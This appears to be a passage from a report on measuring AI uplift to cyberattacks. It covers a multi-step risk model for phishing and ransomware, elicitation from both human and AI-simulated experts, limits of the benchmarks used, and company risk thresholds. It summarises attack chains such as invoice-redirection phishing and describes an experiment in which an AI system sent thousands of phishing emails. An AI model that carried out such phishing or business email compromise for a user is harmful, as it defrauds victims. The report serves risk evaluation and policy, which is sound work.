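They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied each step's chance of success, given success at the one before. In one scenario, criminals target small firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Five of the steps have baseline success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. The remaining steps reduce the overall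 success rate to 6.4%. With 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the baseline damage is $102 million a year.

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. Experts judged what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task. The "current" level in the results is based on the best scores available in October 2025. The "saturated" level describes an AI system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

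The researchers approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had 50 such judgements to make. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

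Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight. It answered as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step combined the estimates by random sampling. A computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gave a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure. Each draw used the same expert for all the factors, to preserve any general tendency that person had to guess high or low.

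### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift compares the total number of attempts:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI).

If the damage per success stays the same, efficacy uplift and volume uplift multiply to give the change in total damage. In the Braunschweig experiment, if clicks count as successes, the AI system's efficacy uplift per email sent was about 0.42 over the human spear phisher, a researcher. Its volume uplift was about 33, because it sent 3,310 emails and the researcher sent 100. The product is about 14, which matches the ratio of the AI system's 330 clicks to the researcher's 24.

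The split between efficacy and volume depends on what counts as an attempt. In an invented campaign of 1,000 emails, each with a 0.2% chance of leading to an account takeover, the chance of at least one takeover is about 86%. If AI lets the attacker send 2,000 emails instead, that chance rises to 98%. An evaluator who counts emails would report a volume uplift of 2 and no efficacy uplift, while one who counts campaigns would report an efficacy uplift of 1.14 and no volume uplift. Both are correct, but their figures aren't comparable.

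Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers compared pairs of scenarios that differed in victim size. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but made little difference to the number attacking large ones. The researchers had no such pair for phishing, where comparing attacks on password-only accounts with attacks on accounts that also have multi-factor authentication would have been informative.

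### What the model found for phishing

The attacker in the phishing scenario is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The targets are small and medium-sized firms or regional banks. The attacker researches them from public sources, sends phishing messages, finds a genuine invoice in the victim's inbox and changes its details so that the payment goes to the wrong account. In one of the real cases behind the scenario, a man redirected $470,000 by impersonating a construction company's employee.

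Of the nine scenarios, phishing had the largest increase in total damage at the current level of AI. Attacks became both more numerous and more likely to succeed. Phishing also had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks at both levels of AI ability. The other was in a scenario where criminals buy stolen passwords and use them to steal data. There, current AI increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success.

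The simulated experts justified the phishing result by saying that AI could already help write personalised emails and gather information about targets, much of which a chatbot can do. Their main reasons did not include work in the inbox, where a computer-use agent might help most. The baseline also assumes that attackers get no significant help from AI, so the result can't isolate what computer use adds.

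The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts predicted that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. This is debatable for phishing, since the Braunschweig system wrote to thousands of people for about $120 and existing criminal services provide the infrastructure.

The paper prints the full set of values only for small-firm ransomware. It presents the phishing results as charts, so readers can't check the number of amateurs or the success rate assumed in the phishing baseline. The ransomware values still give an idea of how uncertain such estimates are. The table shows the most likely value for several factors, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets where the paper gives them. The values with AI come from the simulated experts.

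| Factor | Without AI | Current AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |

The uncertainty ranges are far wider than the changes attributed to AI. Current AI raises the most likely estimate of the chance of getting into the network by 6 percentage points, but the range around the new estimate is 18% to 93%.

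### Weaknesses in the estimates

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift from current AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical problem. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even if the best guess rises.

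The researchers calculated the average of a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b as

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

In an invented baseline, the low, most likely and high estimates of the number of criminal groups are 1, 10 and 70, which give a weighted average of 18.5. If the estimates with AI are 5, 12 and 25, the weighted average is 13. The most likely number has risen by a fifth, while the average has fallen by about 30%. Evaluators should therefore check that an apparent uplift or decline doesn't come from a change in how people expressed their uncertainty.

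The human experts disagreed with each other much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, and in some cases the human experts predicted an increase in total ransomware damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

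This is a particular problem for the phishing result, which depends heavily on an increase in the number of attacks. If the simulated experts were as cautious about phishing as they were about ransomware, they understated the uplift. But the human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert apparently didn't notice the baseline and gave a value with AI that was a third of it. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and forecasters expected five times as many people to succeed with AI as did.

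The choice of benchmarks is the most serious weakness for phishing. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can persuade someone or operate an ordinary email account, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. If a new agent became much better at working in an inbox but no better at hacking puzzles, its scores and the predicted phishing damage would stay the same. The predicted damage could also rise for an agent that improved only at the puzzles, even though it would be no more useful to a phisher.

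Many of the human experts also found it hard to generalise from a hacking benchmark to ransom negotiation, the step in their scenario that most resembles persuasion. It was among the steps they disagreed on most. Some argued that a model's skill at coding used to be a good sign of its skill at writing, but that newer training methods have weakened the connection.

Even as a measure of hacking skill, the scores were inexact because the researchers converted them roughly. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The experts therefore judged a hypothetical AI system with different abilities from the agent that was tested.

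The model also assumes that every attacker in a scenario uses AI and that safeguards don't stop them, and it leaves out improvements in defences. Its results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what attackers could gain than to a forecast. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. For phishing, even that use is doubtful until human experts have estimated the scenario using more relevant tests.

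A critic in the online discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* questions whether we learn much more from multiplying such estimates than from asking experts for their overall judgement. The critic says modelling contributes more in nuclear safety, but agrees that making experts explain their predictions helps others check them. The objection is fair when every factor is a guess, but less persuasive for phishing, because researchers have measured click and submission rates and could measure several of the later steps.

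### Adding new evidence

The SaferAI model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one affects those that depend on it. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. They would combine benchmarks, expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and information about real threats, and update the result as evidence arrives. Their phishing example demonstrates the method but ends when the email is opened and does not set a risk threshold.

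The appeal of this approach is that it makes the effect of each new finding explicit. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent at least doubles account takeovers. A trial then gives a positive result, which would happen 80% of the time if the agent did double takeovers and 20% of the time if it didn't. The revised probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

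Counting the same trial twice, an easy mistake to make with figures like Microsoft's 54% click rate, would raise the probability to 87%.

### Which measurement would help most

Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about total damage. Uplift is easier to estimate because part of that uncertainty cancels out. If nobody knows whether there are 1,000 or 10,000 phishers, the total damage is uncertain by a factor of ten. But if an agent makes each of them 50% more successful and changes nothing else, uplift is 1.5 in both cases.

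The most useful measurement is probably how much human time an account takeover requires with and without an agent. Human experts disagreed most about quantities, and working time limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose estimates of efficacy uplift range from 1 to 2 and estimates of volume uplift from 1 to 10, so that their product ranges from 1 to 20. Measuring efficacy uplift at 1.5 would leave a range of 1.5 to 15, while measuring volume uplift at 3 would leave a range of only 3 to 6.

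A trial on test accounts could measure working time and success rates. If an agent reduced the time per attempt from 60 minutes to 20, an attacker working the same hours could make at most three times as many attempts. The trial could also measure what share of novices can complete an attack with the agent but not without it. It couldn't show how many of them would turn to crime, so an evaluator would still need experts to estimate the number of new attackers.

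### What companies count as meaningful uplift

Most large AI developers have published frameworks that specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues compiled the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026, some of which appear below in shortened form.

| Company | What would cross the threshold | How much change it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Removing obstacles to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | No number |
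| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft ("High") | Helping attackers of low to medium skill cause serious disruption or destruction | "Meaningful" |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate their use | More than public research and tools provide |
| Magic | Making it cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure | At least ten times cheaper |
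| Meta | Automating whole scams, from gaining a victim's trust to moving the money | Much cheaper than black-market services |

Anthropic's threshold at the time covered sophisticated, destructive attacks. The company rewrote its policy in February. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on its models to refuse dangerous requests. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not set a threshold for it either.

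Magic's is the only company threshold that quantifies the change, and its number is for hacking rather than phishing. Microsoft's threshold uses the word "meaningful", which could mean a 10% increase in successful attacks or a tenfold one. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for relying on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence, and argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when estimates are uncertain.

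Meta's threshold is the closest to phishing, and it sensibly uses the services that criminals can already buy as its baseline. Amazon likewise excludes help already available from public tools. OpenAI's threshold might cover an agent that takes over accounts from start to finish, depending on whether an account with multi-factor authentication counts as reasonably well defended.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that these frameworks address high-severity or extreme risks. A single phishing attack rarely qualifies, but the total harm can be large. Americans reported $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. If agents increased those losses by 10%, they would add $300 million in damage a year, which a threshold based only on the percentage increase could miss.

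A threshold for agents in credential phishing could be much more specific. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards if an agent at least halves the human time needed to take over a test account with multi-factor authentication, compared with a phishing kit and a chatbot running on the same model. The company would also need to say how certain the result must be. Suppose a trial found that attackers with the agent needed between 30% and 80% as much time as those without it. The company would have to strengthen safeguards if its rule required them until it had ruled out a halving, but not if the rule required them only after it had proof of one.
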